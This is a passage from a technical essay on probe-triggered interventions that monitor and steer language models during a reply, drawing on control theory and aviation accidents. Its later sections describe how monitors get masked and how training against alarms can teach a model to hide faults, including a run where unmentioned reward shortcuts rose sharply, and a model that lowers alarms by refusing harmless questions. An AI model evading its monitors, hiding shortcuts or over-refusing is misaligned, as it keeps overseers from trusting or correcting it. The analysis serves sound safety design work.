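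Λ > (*C*<sub>B</sub> − *C*<sub>A</sub>) / ((*e*<sub>B</sub> − *e*<sub>A</sub>) × *C*<sub>M</sub>) × (1 − π) / π

where Λ is again the likelihood ratio, *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed fault and π the base rate. The next table assumes one fault in 10,000 exchanges and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The harms and success rates are also assumptions, which a developer would have to replace with measurements.

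| Action | Can the loop undo it? | Harm of a false alarm | Faults stopped | Best choice above a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Yes, from the next token | 0.05 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Hidden rollback | Yes, but the user waits | 0.1 | 70% | 5 |
| Fallback model | At the next turn | 0.2 | 80% | 10 |
| Refusal | Only if the user asks again | 1 | 100% | 40 |

The system runs a second detector before taking any of these actions because doing so leaves the reply unchanged, and a ratio of about 0.1 is enough to justify it. Refusal needs a ratio of 10 if the only alternative is to do nothing. If a fallback is available, refusal needs a ratio of 40, because the fallback already stops most faults and causes a fifth as much harm as refusal. A designer who adds a milder action should therefore raise the threshold for the harsher one.

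Suspending an account doesn't fit in the table. It protects the current exchange no better than a refusal does, so its only added benefit is in later exchanges. The evidence for it should therefore come from a pattern of requests, and a person should review that evidence, because a mistake can lock an innocent user out for days.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off. The company launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model, and accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. After it retrained the classifier, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Such a broad classifier would have been much harder to justify if every alarm had led to a refusal.

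### Hysteresis, hold times and release

The loop also needs a rule for ending an intervention. If the only threshold is 0.7 and the score runs 0.72, 0.66, 0.73, 0.68, 0.71, the intervention switches on or off at every token. Hysteresis prevents this chatter by using two thresholds. The intervention starts when the score rises above τ<sub>on</sub>, ends when it falls below a lower value τ<sub>off</sub>, and otherwise stays unchanged. With τ<sub>on</sub> = 0.7 and τ<sub>off</sub> = 0.4, the same scores switch the intervention on once and leave it on. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the score's normal variation between tokens.

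A minimum hold time keeps the intervention on for a fixed period regardless of the score. Hu and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which a single rollback keeps the intervention on until the end of the reply. At the highest strength, this reduced harmful replies from 4.57% to 3.54% but lowered the quality score from 49.6 to 45.4. At lower strengths, repeated checking was slightly safer. Anthropic's API keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour, since the main model would probably decline again. A hold also multiplies the harm from a false alarm. If each wrongly switched conversation stays on the weaker model for ten turns instead of one, the 2,000 extra poor answers a day become 20,000.

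A correction can lower the probe score without ending the fault, so requiring a change in the cause of the alarm before returning to normal operation is safer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can return to the stronger model at any time, but the conversation may fall back again while it still contains the original request. Editing the request often helps. OpenAI lifts its account-level checks once a temporary period has passed and recent activity no longer meets its criteria. New risky activity extends the period.

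Holding the last good value can be dangerous when the hold ends. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes in several measurements, including the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), the flight computers filtered out such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever a reading differed too much from the others, then returning to the live signal. The filter worked unless a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. When one did, the computers used it as a valid reading and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

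Every hold should end with a fresh check of the signal. Ettifouri and colleagues' controller, for example, holds for two windows after each intervention. A loop that ignores alarms during a hold should treat the first high score afterwards as new evidence that needs confirmation, and the designer should test the loop with spikes spaced exactly one hold apart.

### Limits on repeated action

A correction that is harmless once can be dangerous if the loop repeats it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS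 activated again five seconds after they stopped. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar sequence, killing 157 people.

Before the aircraft returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required changes to MCAS. The new software compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome its total effect by pulling back on the control column.

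A detect-then-intervene loop should cap the total effect of all corrections that depend on one detector, as well as the size of each correction. A steering vector that passes every test at strength 1 may ruin the text if the loop adds it again after each of five alarms. Ettifouri and colleagues allow at most three new attempts. In the process-plant design of Vyas and colleagues, an engineered safety system takes over once the validator has rejected a fixed number of proposals. They recommend counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of all failures, since a proposal that fails for a new reason may still be progress. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) also sets a time limit, because a valid plan is useless to the plant if it arrives too late.

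A language-model loop could try two rollbacks, then switch to a fallback model, then refuse. Who can override an alarm should depend on the fault. A user can safely dismiss a false alarm about fabrication after checking the source, but an attacker would dismiss every alarm about misuse, so only the developer should be able to override misuse alarms.

The loop also needs a limit on automatic switching across all users. If a model update raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 30%, the loop would send 300,000 exchanges a day to a fallback model that might have capacity for 20,000, and most of the rest would end in refusals. A sudden jump in alarms should alert an engineer and stop automatic switching for low-risk faults. For high-risk faults, the loop should keep holding replies back, because otherwise an attacker could disable it by triggering enough alarms.

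## How an intervention corrupts the signal that triggered it

A lower probe score after an intervention doesn't prove that the model has stopped inventing court cases. The thresholds and detection delays calculated so far can't show whether it has, because they are based on the assumption that nothing interferes with the model while the detector collects evidence.

### Masking and chatter in one equation

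Suppose a feature *x*, such as the raw score of a fabrication probe, changes from token to token according to

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *f*

Here *u* is the intervention and *f* is the fault, which is 0 in a healthy reply and 0.5 in a faulty one. The loop raises an alarm when *x* is above 2. Without intervention, if *x* starts at 0 in a faulty reply, it rises above 2 at the fifth token and settles at 5.

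If the loop applies *u* = −0.4*x* at every token, the rule becomes *x*(*t*+1) = 0.5*x*(*t*) + 0.5, and *x* settles at 1. The loop never raises an alarm, although the fault *f* is still 0.5, which engineers call masking. Masking matters here because the designer wants to prevent fabrication, and *x* is only a feature that tends to accompany it. If the fault also reaches the text by a route that bypasses *x*, the model keeps inventing cases while *x* stays too low to trigger an alarm.

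If the loop instead applies the same correction only during an alarm, the alarm switches on and off:

| Token | *x* | Alarm | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.05 | on | −0.82 |
| 6 | 1.52 | off | 0 |
| 7 | 1.87 | off | 0 |
| 8 | 2.18 | on | −0.87 |
| 9 | 1.59 | off | 0 |
| 10 | 1.93 | off | 0 |
| 11 | 2.24 | on | −0.90 |

The values approach a repeating cycle of 2.28, 1.64 and 1.97, with an alarm at every third token. This repeated switching is called chatter. In a log it would look like a series of brief faults, each corrected, although there is one continuous fault. Adding hysteresis, so that correction continues until *x* falls below a release level of 1.2, only lengthens the cycle to three tokens on and three off. The switching stops if the release level is below 1, because *x* settles at 1 under correction and the correction stays on.

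Frequent switching may also harm the text. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compared steering once, before the first arithmetic step of a solution, with steering before every such step and at further points, on 512 problems per setting. More frequent steering changed more outcomes, but mainly by making more results worse. No detector triggered the steering, so this is evidence about repeated edits, not chatter itself.

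### Subtracting the known action

The engineering cure is to monitor the same residual as for the water tank, the part of *x* that neither its own past nor the intervention explains:

*r*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*+1) − 0.9*x*(*t*) − *u*(*t*)

Substituting the rule for *x* gives *r* = *f*, whatever the intervention does. The residual is 0.5 without correction, under continuous correction and at every token of the chatter cycle. It drops to 0 one token after the fault ends, even if the correction is still on, so it can also be used to decide when to stop correcting. Vyas and colleagues recommend a similar check for slow recovery actions in process plants. Monitoring software compares the actual trajectory with the one predicted before the action.

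The residual requires two numbers that nobody knows for a language model: how much of the feature carries over to the next token, and how much an edit changes it. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use almost the same equation to analyse a steering loop:

*s*(*t*+1) = φ*s*(*t*) + (1 − φ)*s*<sub>0</sub> + *g* *m*(*t*) + noise

The score *s* measures how well the activations match the desired behaviour, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is its level without steering. The variable *m* is 1 if the loop steers at token *t* and 0 otherwise, φ is the carry-over, and *g* is the steering gain. A designer could estimate φ and *g* by regressing each score on the previous score and the previous edit.

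Data from the running loop may be useless for this regression. If the loop always applies *u* = −0.4*x*, healthy replies follow *x*(*t*+1) = 0.5*x*(*t*). A carry-over of 0.9 with an edit effect of 1 and a carry-over of 0.7 with an effect of 0.5 both fit these data perfectly. The designer has to add edits that don't depend on the score, for example by steering at randomly chosen tokens. The replies must also be healthy, because a model fitted to faulty ones would learn to predict the fault, which would remove it from the residual.

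Errors in the estimates can make an intervention prolong itself. If an edit has only 80% of its assumed effect and the loop holds *u* at −0.5 during a healthy reply, the residual is 0.1 instead of 0, so the unnecessary correction produces evidence of a fault. With an alarm threshold of 0.25, any correction stronger than 1.25 keeps the alarm on.

The gain may not have a single value. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that a steering vector had almost no effect when scaled to match the activation change that occurs naturally as the model does the task. The much larger vector conventionally used did change the answers. A gain measured with small, safe edits may therefore be wrong for the edits a loop uses.

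Edits also affect many later tokens. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, the effect of an edit lasted about 32 tokens. The simple equation is plausible in this respect, because with a carry-over of 0.9, about 3% of an edit's effect remains after 32 tokens. If the effect fades less regularly, the designer has to estimate each recent edit's contribution separately and subtract it.

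### Where to read and where to write

In a transformer, the designer can avoid part of this problem by choosing carefully which layers to monitor and edit. An edit at layer ℓ and token *t* changes the higher layers at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. Layers up to ℓ draw only on the layers below them, so the edit can affect them only by changing which tokens the model writes.

| Where the probe reads | Effect at the same token | Effect at later tokens |
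|---|---|---|
| Below the edit, or in the same layer before it | None | Only through the generated text |
| In the same layer, directly after the edit | Immediate and exactly known | Through the text, plus the direct effect of each new edit |
| In a higher layer | Immediate, after processing by the layers between | Through the text and through attention |

For a probe directly after the edit, the immediate effect follows from the probe's equation. Its raw score is *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*, so adding α*v* to the activations changes the score to

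*z* + α(*w*·*v*)

If *w* has length 1, subtracting 4*w* from the activations lowers the raw score from 2 to −2 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. Both change before the model has computed anything from the edited activations, so the new score contains no information about whether the edit worked.

The problem is especially clear with calibrated edits. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scales its corrections so that a strength of 1 moves the average faulty activations exactly onto the healthy average. A probe that reads the activations just after such an edit would always indicate a complete recovery.

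How much an edit stands out depends on its direction as well as its size. According to *Steering Awareness* (2025), the best linear detector for an edit α*v* has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

if activations follow a bell curve with covariance Σ. This is the size of the edit as the Mahalanobis distance measures it. Steering along a direction that rarely varies is therefore very likely to disturb a probe above it that gives weight to that direction.

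The designer can subtract α(*w*·*v*) from the score of a probe that reads the activations directly after the edit. For a probe in a later layer, the software can process the current token twice, with and without the edit, and use the score from the unedited run. This takes extra computation for every steered token. The effects of earlier edits also remain in the cache, unless the software keeps a second cache without them.

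Reading below the edit adds no computation, but it may make the probe less accurate. In the comparison of directions described earlier, the best layers for detecting high stakes and sycophancy were much higher than the best layers for steering. Choosing the best layer for each task separately therefore puts the probe above the edit, which disturbs its reading immediately. Lu and colleagues' clamping is easier to combine with a probe because it edits only upper layers, leaving the lower ones for detection.

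Cheng, Gan and colleagues' rollback loop edits along each probe's own direction, which would be a poor design if the loop kept monitoring after its first alarm. Eshraghi and colleagues also use the same direction, in one layer, for both reading and steering, but their loop computes the score before it makes the edit, so earlier edits can affect the score only through the text.

Steering can still mask a fault from a probe at a lower layer, because it changes the text that the model then processes. If steering makes the model write in a cautious tone, the probe may respond to the tone and give a healthy score even though the cited cases are still invented. The probe can also miss a fault that arises only in the layers above it.

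The closest measured case of masking comes from *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions. The researchers steered Qwen 3 32B along Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis at increasing strength. The activations moved smoothly back towards their normal position, but a judge's score of the visible behaviour didn't recover, and the correlation between the two was −0.80. A monitor on the axis would therefore have shown a successful correction. The result comes from one model steered at one layer, and no alarm triggered the steering.

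An edit along a probe's direction always changes the score of a probe that reads after it, but it could easily fail to change the behaviour as intended. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weight vector. In its tests, which were all small, the outputs changed but did not move in the intended direction. A designer therefore needs evidence other than the probe's score that the behaviour has changed as intended.

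### When detector and controller can be designed separately

Control engineers often design the part that estimates a system's state and the part that acts on it independently. The separation principle states when this is safe. Take the observer from the section on fault signals, and let the controller use its estimate, so that *u* = −*Kĥ*. With *e* = *h* − *ĥ* as the estimation error, the two parts follow

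*h*(*k*+1) = (*A* − *BK*) *h*(*k*) + *BK* *e*(*k*)

*e*(*k*+1) = (*A* − *LC*) *e*(*k*)

The second equation doesn't contain *K*. The observer receives the same commands as the plant, so the effect of those commands cancels out of the error. The whole loop is stable if *A* − *BK* and *A* − *LC* are each stable, so one engineer can choose *K* while another chooses *L*. If the noise is also Gaussian and the cost quadratic, combining the best observer with the best controller gives the best possible loop.

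This requires a linear plant, exact knowledge of its equations and a controller that uses the continuous estimate. A detect-then-intervene loop has a nonlinear plant with unknown equations, and usually acts on a yes-or-no alarm. If the observer assumes an edit effect of *B̂* when the true effect is *B*, the error equation becomes

*e*(*k*+1) = (*A* − *LC*) *e*(*k*) + (*B* − *B̂*) *u*(*k*)

and every correction now disturbs the detector.

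Alarms can also make a loop unstable even when each of its controllers works well in its intended condition. Consider a plant that grows by 20% per step without control, *x*(*t*+1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*). The actuator normally has *b* = 1, and a fault reduces *b* to 0.2. The normal controller applies *u* = −0.9*x*. After an alarm, the supervisor makes the correction five times as strong to compensate for the weak actuator. The table gives the factor that multiplies *x* at each step.

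| Actuator | Normal controller | Controller after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.3 | −3.3 |
| Faulty | 1.02 | 0.3 |

A late alarm does little harm here, since *x* grows by only 43% in 18 steps. But a false alarm that lasts five steps multiplies the magnitude of *x* by almost 400 and flips its sign at every step. With other numbers, the delay could be the greater danger. The effects of detection delay and false-alarm rate on stability therefore depend on the controllers.

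A language-model loop could make a similar mistake with languages. The Assistant Axis points in a different direction in Swahili, so an English vector needs about 2.6 times its usual strength to steer Swahili replies. If the loop mistook an English reply for Swahili, it would steer about 2.6 times too hard.

Imperfect detection can damage a control system's stability, performance and reliability, according to Li, Zhao and Yang's *Reliability Modeling of Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (2007), which cites Mariton's *Detection delays, false alarm rates and the reconfiguration of control systems* (1989) on this point. Li, Zhao and Yang model the true condition of the plant and the condition reported by the detector as two random processes. The reported condition changes at rates that depend on the true condition, and a mismatch between the two represents a missed fault, a false alarm or a wrong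 diagnosis.

The time a loop spends in the wrong state depends on how long each wrong verdict lasts, as well as how often one occurs. If a false alarm starts after 10,000 healthy tokens on average and clears after 20, the loop spends 0.2% of healthy tokens in the wrong state. If the alarm takes 1,000 tokens to clear, the share rises to 9%, even though the average run length is still 10,000 tokens.

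Li, Zhao and Yang also allow performance to briefly exceed its limits. They define reliability as the probability that no violation lasts longer than a hard deadline, beyond which the plant generally can't recover. For streamed text, a natural deadline is the length of the hidden buffer, because the user never sees a fault that the loop corrects within it.

Aberkane and Kinnaert (2008), in *Threshold Selection Based on Closed-loop Performance for Fault Detection Schemes*, observe that researchers had often developed detection and reconfiguration separately. Those working on reconfiguration typically assumed a perfect detector, while those working on detection judged detectors by delay and false alarms, regardless of how the corrected system performed. In Aberkane and Kinnaert's design, an alarm makes the system replace a faulty sensor with a software estimate based on the other sensors. The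 estimate is less accurate than a healthy sensor, so tolerating a small sensor error may be better than replacing the sensor. They choose the threshold that minimises the expected control error over the whole mission, accounting for false alarms, detection delays and faults of different sizes.

The one-variable example shows why the threshold and the correction should be chosen together. With a correction of −*kx*, a faulty reply settles at 0.5 / (0.1 + *k*). If this level is below the threshold of 2, the alarm switches off and the fault triggers it again, which causes chatter. A gain of *k* = 0.4 gives a level of 1, which causes chatter, while a gain of 0.1 gives 2.5, which keeps the alarm on. A designer tuning only the correction would choose 0.4 because it lowers the score further. To use that gain without chatter, the designer has to lower the threshold below 1 or switch to the residual.

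### Integral windup

An integral term can push *x* to exactly 0 by settling at *u* = −0.5. The fault then no longer shows in *x*, only in the size of the correction, so the loop should log its corrections as well as its probe scores.

Windup occurs when the correction is limited but the sum used to compute it is not. Let the correction *u* be −0.05 times the sum of all values of *x* so far, limited to at most 0.3 in size so that steering doesn't ruin the text. This is too weak to cancel a fault of 0.5, so *x* settles at 2. The sum keeps growing and reaches about 193 after 100 tokens, which would give a correction of 9.6 in size without the limit.

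After the fault ends, the controller keeps pushing at full strength for about 77 more tokens while this sum shrinks, which drives *x* almost to −3. In a language model, the controller would keep steering a reply that is already healthy, perhaps until the reply ends. PID Steering avoids the problem because it computes its corrections in advance.

One remedy is to stop adding errors while the correction is at its limit. Eshraghi and colleagues instead use a leaky integral *ē*, an exponential moving average of the errors *e* with a weight of β on the newest one. Old errors fade from it, and it can't exceed the largest error. The loop steers at the current token with a probability equal to a baseline plus κ<sub>p</sub>*e* + κ<sub>i</sub>*ē*, limited to between 0 and 1, where κ<sub>p</sub> and κ<sub>i</sub> are gains.

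A leaky integral leaves part of the error in place. In the one-variable example, the steady level is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4 + *c*), where *c* is the leaky integral's gain, so a gain of 0.4 lowers it from 1 to 0.56. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that their linear model is stable if *a* = φ − *g*κ<sub>p</sub> is at least 0 and less than 1, and

0 ≤ *g*κ<sub>i</sub> < (2 − β)(1 + *a*) / β

With φ = 0.9, *g*κ<sub>p</sub> = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is 28.5, far above any gain a designer would want. The proof assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover saturation, where windup would occur.

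### Exposing a masked fault with a test signal

If the designer can't build a reliable residual, the loop can change its own action and check the response. In the masked example, continuous correction holds *x* at 1 while the fault persists. If the loop pauses the correction, *x* rises to 1.4, 1.76 and 2.08 over the next three tokens, and the alarm goes off at the third. If the fault has ended, *x* has already fallen to about 0 and stays there during the pause.

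*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which only observes the system, from active diagnosis, which adds an input to reveal faults. It credits Campbell and Nikoukhah (2004) with a method for designing test signals that guarantee detection in linear systems with bounded uncertainty. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) gives the example of lightly tapping the brakes to find a fault that normal driving doesn't reveal.

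Some faults cannot be detected without such a test. If an actuator has lost its effect but the controller is not using it, every residual is zero. Similarly, if a steering vector stopped working after a model update, the failure would go unnoticed until the next real fault.

The choice of input can affect how quickly a fault is detected and whether it can be diagnosed reliably. In *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024), detecting a single fault took anywhere from one step to more than 40, depending on the constant input. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) simulated a system under feedback control in which reliable diagnosis was impossible without a test signal. With a test signal of limited energy, the paper's algorithm found the right diagnosis after 400 steps.

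A larger input can make a fault harder to detect, because the detection threshold must widen with the input when the model is uncertain. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) shows that the input hides a fault if it widens the threshold faster than it enlarges the fault's effect. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) warns that test signals can also push a plant off target or towards its safety limits.

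A language model has an advantage here because the software can copy its state mid-reply. The software can pause the correction in the copy, generate 20 tokens that the user never sees, score them and discard them. It should first recompute the copy's cache without the earlier edits, because their effects could otherwise hide the fault there too. Running this test once every 200 tokens adds about 10% to the number of tokens generated for steered replies, or about 0.1% overall if the loop steers 1% of traffic.

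### Networks that compensate for edits

A network may also counteract an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) removed the output of individual attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. When the removed output came from a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's preferred token. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some feed-forward layers that normally suppress the preferred token suppressed it less.

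In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads on general text and found that the rest of the network compensated for the loss, an effect known as self-repair, in several model families. The compensation was partial and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes overcorrecting. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

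Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, and found one or two neurons in each that carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal of these neurons in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to that of the opposite verdict (−1), and measured the contributions of later components. Each contribution followed a line:

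contribution = constant + γλ

Of 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. This opposition is already present in the untouched model, so removing the neurons releases it rather than creating it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The response levelled off beyond a complete reversal of the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response examined.

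A loop can easily account for later layers that oppose every edit by a constant proportion. If they cancel 30% of each edit, the designer can include a gain of 0.7 when computing the residual. If this compensation varies between tokens, as Rushing and Nanda found, no single gain is right for all of them. An edit made about three times stronger to overcome 70% compensation would be about three times too strong on tokens without compensation. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one narrow task and small ranges of activation, while effective steering often uses larger edits.

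Compensation can also mask a fault. A probe just above the edit reads the corrected activations, but the layers above the probe may undo part of the correction before the model outputs a token.

Models can also recover from steering by correcting themselves in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering every token towards an unrelated concept. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, asked about probability, first wrote about body positions, then said it had made a mistake and returned to the question. It restarted in 7.4% of replies, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of replies. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

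Most of this recovery doesn't seem to require the model to detect the steering. An unsteered copy given the beginning of an off-topic reply restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with half under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a restart, and the continued steering made corrections less likely to succeed.

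On-topic text also partly explains how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a separate relevance scale, steered continuations scored 8.7 without any preceding text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Ordinary text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from a change inside the network.

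In a safety loop, such recovery could return the model to the behaviour the loop is trying to prevent. Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, so similar instructions in a product might increase resistance to steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues didn't test steering for safety or along probe directions. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they may have missed less obvious recoveries.

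### What working loops have and haven't measured

No published experiment appears to have measured masking, chatter or windup in a loop that a probe triggers during a reply. The question often doesn't arise in existing designs. For example, neither Lee and colleagues' gate nor Cheng, Gan and colleagues' loop checks again after intervening. This prevents chatter, but neither system can then detect whether its correction worked.

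Eshraghi and colleagues come closest to a full test, because their loop updates its decision at every token. They used it to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness in text from two models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. At the smallest steering budgets, their two methods changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. In the toxicity experiments, steering half of the tokens with the feedback loop raised the 2-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 23.0 to 23.9, compared with 30.2 for steering a random half and 41.2 for steering every token.

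An external text classifier measured the change in behaviour, so the loop couldn't improve its result just by changing its own score. This is good evidence that token-level feedback can work. But the method without memory did nearly as well at larger budgets, and the task was to shift the tone of whole passages, which didn't require the loop to detect a rare fault, correct it and stop.

The evidence for compensation is stronger because several groups have measured it directly in language models. However, their edits were deliberate ablations or irrelevant concepts. No one yet knows how strongly a model would compensate for a correction triggered by a fabrication or deception probe. The instability from late or false alarms is also only a prediction for language models, based on control theory and simple equations like the ones above.

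## What happens when alarms feed back into training

Feedback within one reply takes seconds, but developers also save the alarms and use them over weeks to build the next version of the system. They can lower the model's reward when an alarm fires during training, or remove examples that trigger alarms from the training data. They can also use alarm rates to choose between checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training) and recalibrate the detector on alarms that people have reviewed.

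### Two ways to lower the alarm rate

The assistant with 100 faults a day has a detector that catches 80 of them. Training could halve these true alarms to 40 a day in two ways that look the same in the alarm log. It could halve the number of faults, which would leave 10 undetected each day, or it could change how the faults appear in the activations so that the detector catches only 40 of 100, which would leave 60 undetected.

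Reinforcement learning can produce either result. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader scores their quality, and the system subtracts a penalty for each alarm. The update then makes the replies with the highest totals more likely, regardless of why a reply raised no alarm.

Suppose a user asks for court decisions on a point that no court has decided. At first, 60% of the model's replies admit this, 30% invent a case and raise an alarm, and 10% invent a case without raising one. The grader gives 0.6 to an honest reply and 0.8 to an invented case, which looks more complete. An alarm costs 0.5. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best possible result of such training multiplies each reply's original probability by e<sup>reward/β</sup>, where β sets the strength of that restraint, and rescales the results to add up to 1.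 With β = 0.1, this gives:

| Reply | Before training | Grader gives inventions 0.8 | Grader checks citations and gives inventions 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Invented case, alarm | 30% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Invented case, no alarm | 10% | 55% | 0.3% |

The alarm rate falls to 1% or less with either grader, but with the careless grader the share of invented cases rises from 40% to 56%. The penalty works well only if the rest of the reward already favours the healthy reply.

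False alarms also distort the training. If developers applied the penalty to ordinary traffic, more than 99% of the penalized replies would be healthy, because only 0.8% of this detector's alarms are true. The model could lower its alarm rate most by avoiding whatever triggers false alarms, for example by refusing harmless questions about computer security.

Filtering the training data has a similar weakness. Removing every flagged exchange from a million leaves the 20 of the 100 faults that the detector misses. Choosing between checkpoints applies less pressure, but if 20 checkpoints produce equally many faults, the one with the lowest alarm rate may have the faults that are hardest to detect.

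### Google's accidental penalty

Google has measured this problem in a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company accidentally penalized the model's reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

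Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the actual number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the terms would have recorded a large improvement.

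In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the terms appeared about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google cites it as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This evidence concerns text. For activations, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) explains that research has found training against probes can improve a model's behaviour or merely lower the probe score, depending on the detector and the training method.

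### Probes as a reward

The strongest case for training on probe scores comes from work on hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) taught a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled the claims in the model's long answers as supported or unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train two monitoring probes, one to find factual claims and one to flag those that are probably false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and the reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

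During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. Training can therefore raise the score only by changing what the model writes. The researchers also kept the monitoring probes out of the reward, so training never directly rewarded the model for triggering or avoiding the alarm.

The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 35 from inserting corrections into the answer, which made the model more careful in the rest of it, and 13 from the corrections resolving false claims. Most of the benefit depends on intervening while the model runs. Without insertion, the trained system reduced hallucinations by 31%, but the untrained model with monitoring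 and inserted corrections did about as well.

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways in which the result could have been misleading:

- The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less.
- Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The largest drop was 2 points, on a test of general knowledge.
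- In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.
- The reward probes picked equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's.

The last check is the most direct evidence that the probes stayed valid, but the same Gemini-based process labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so a mistake it made in both places would go undetected. The researchers audited labels by hand to limit this risk. They also consider it plausible that training for longer than their 360 steps would eventually favour evading the probes over learning the behaviour.

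The evidence on honesty is also favourable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against dishonesty probes that they kept updating. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and it lost no general ability. New probes trained afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy.

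In the same study, training against harmfulness probes reduced harmful answers but also disrupted the text of many replies. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe penalises a fault without specifying what a good reply looks like, so developers who train on one also need a measure of success that they keep out of training, such as checking whether cited cases exist.

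### Recalibrating on outcomes the loop has changed

To set a threshold by weighing the harm of missed faults against the harm of false alarms, the developer must know what share of exchanges at each probe score are faulty. But once the loop intervenes, nobody sees what the model would have written otherwise, and reviewers usually look only at flagged cases. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan.

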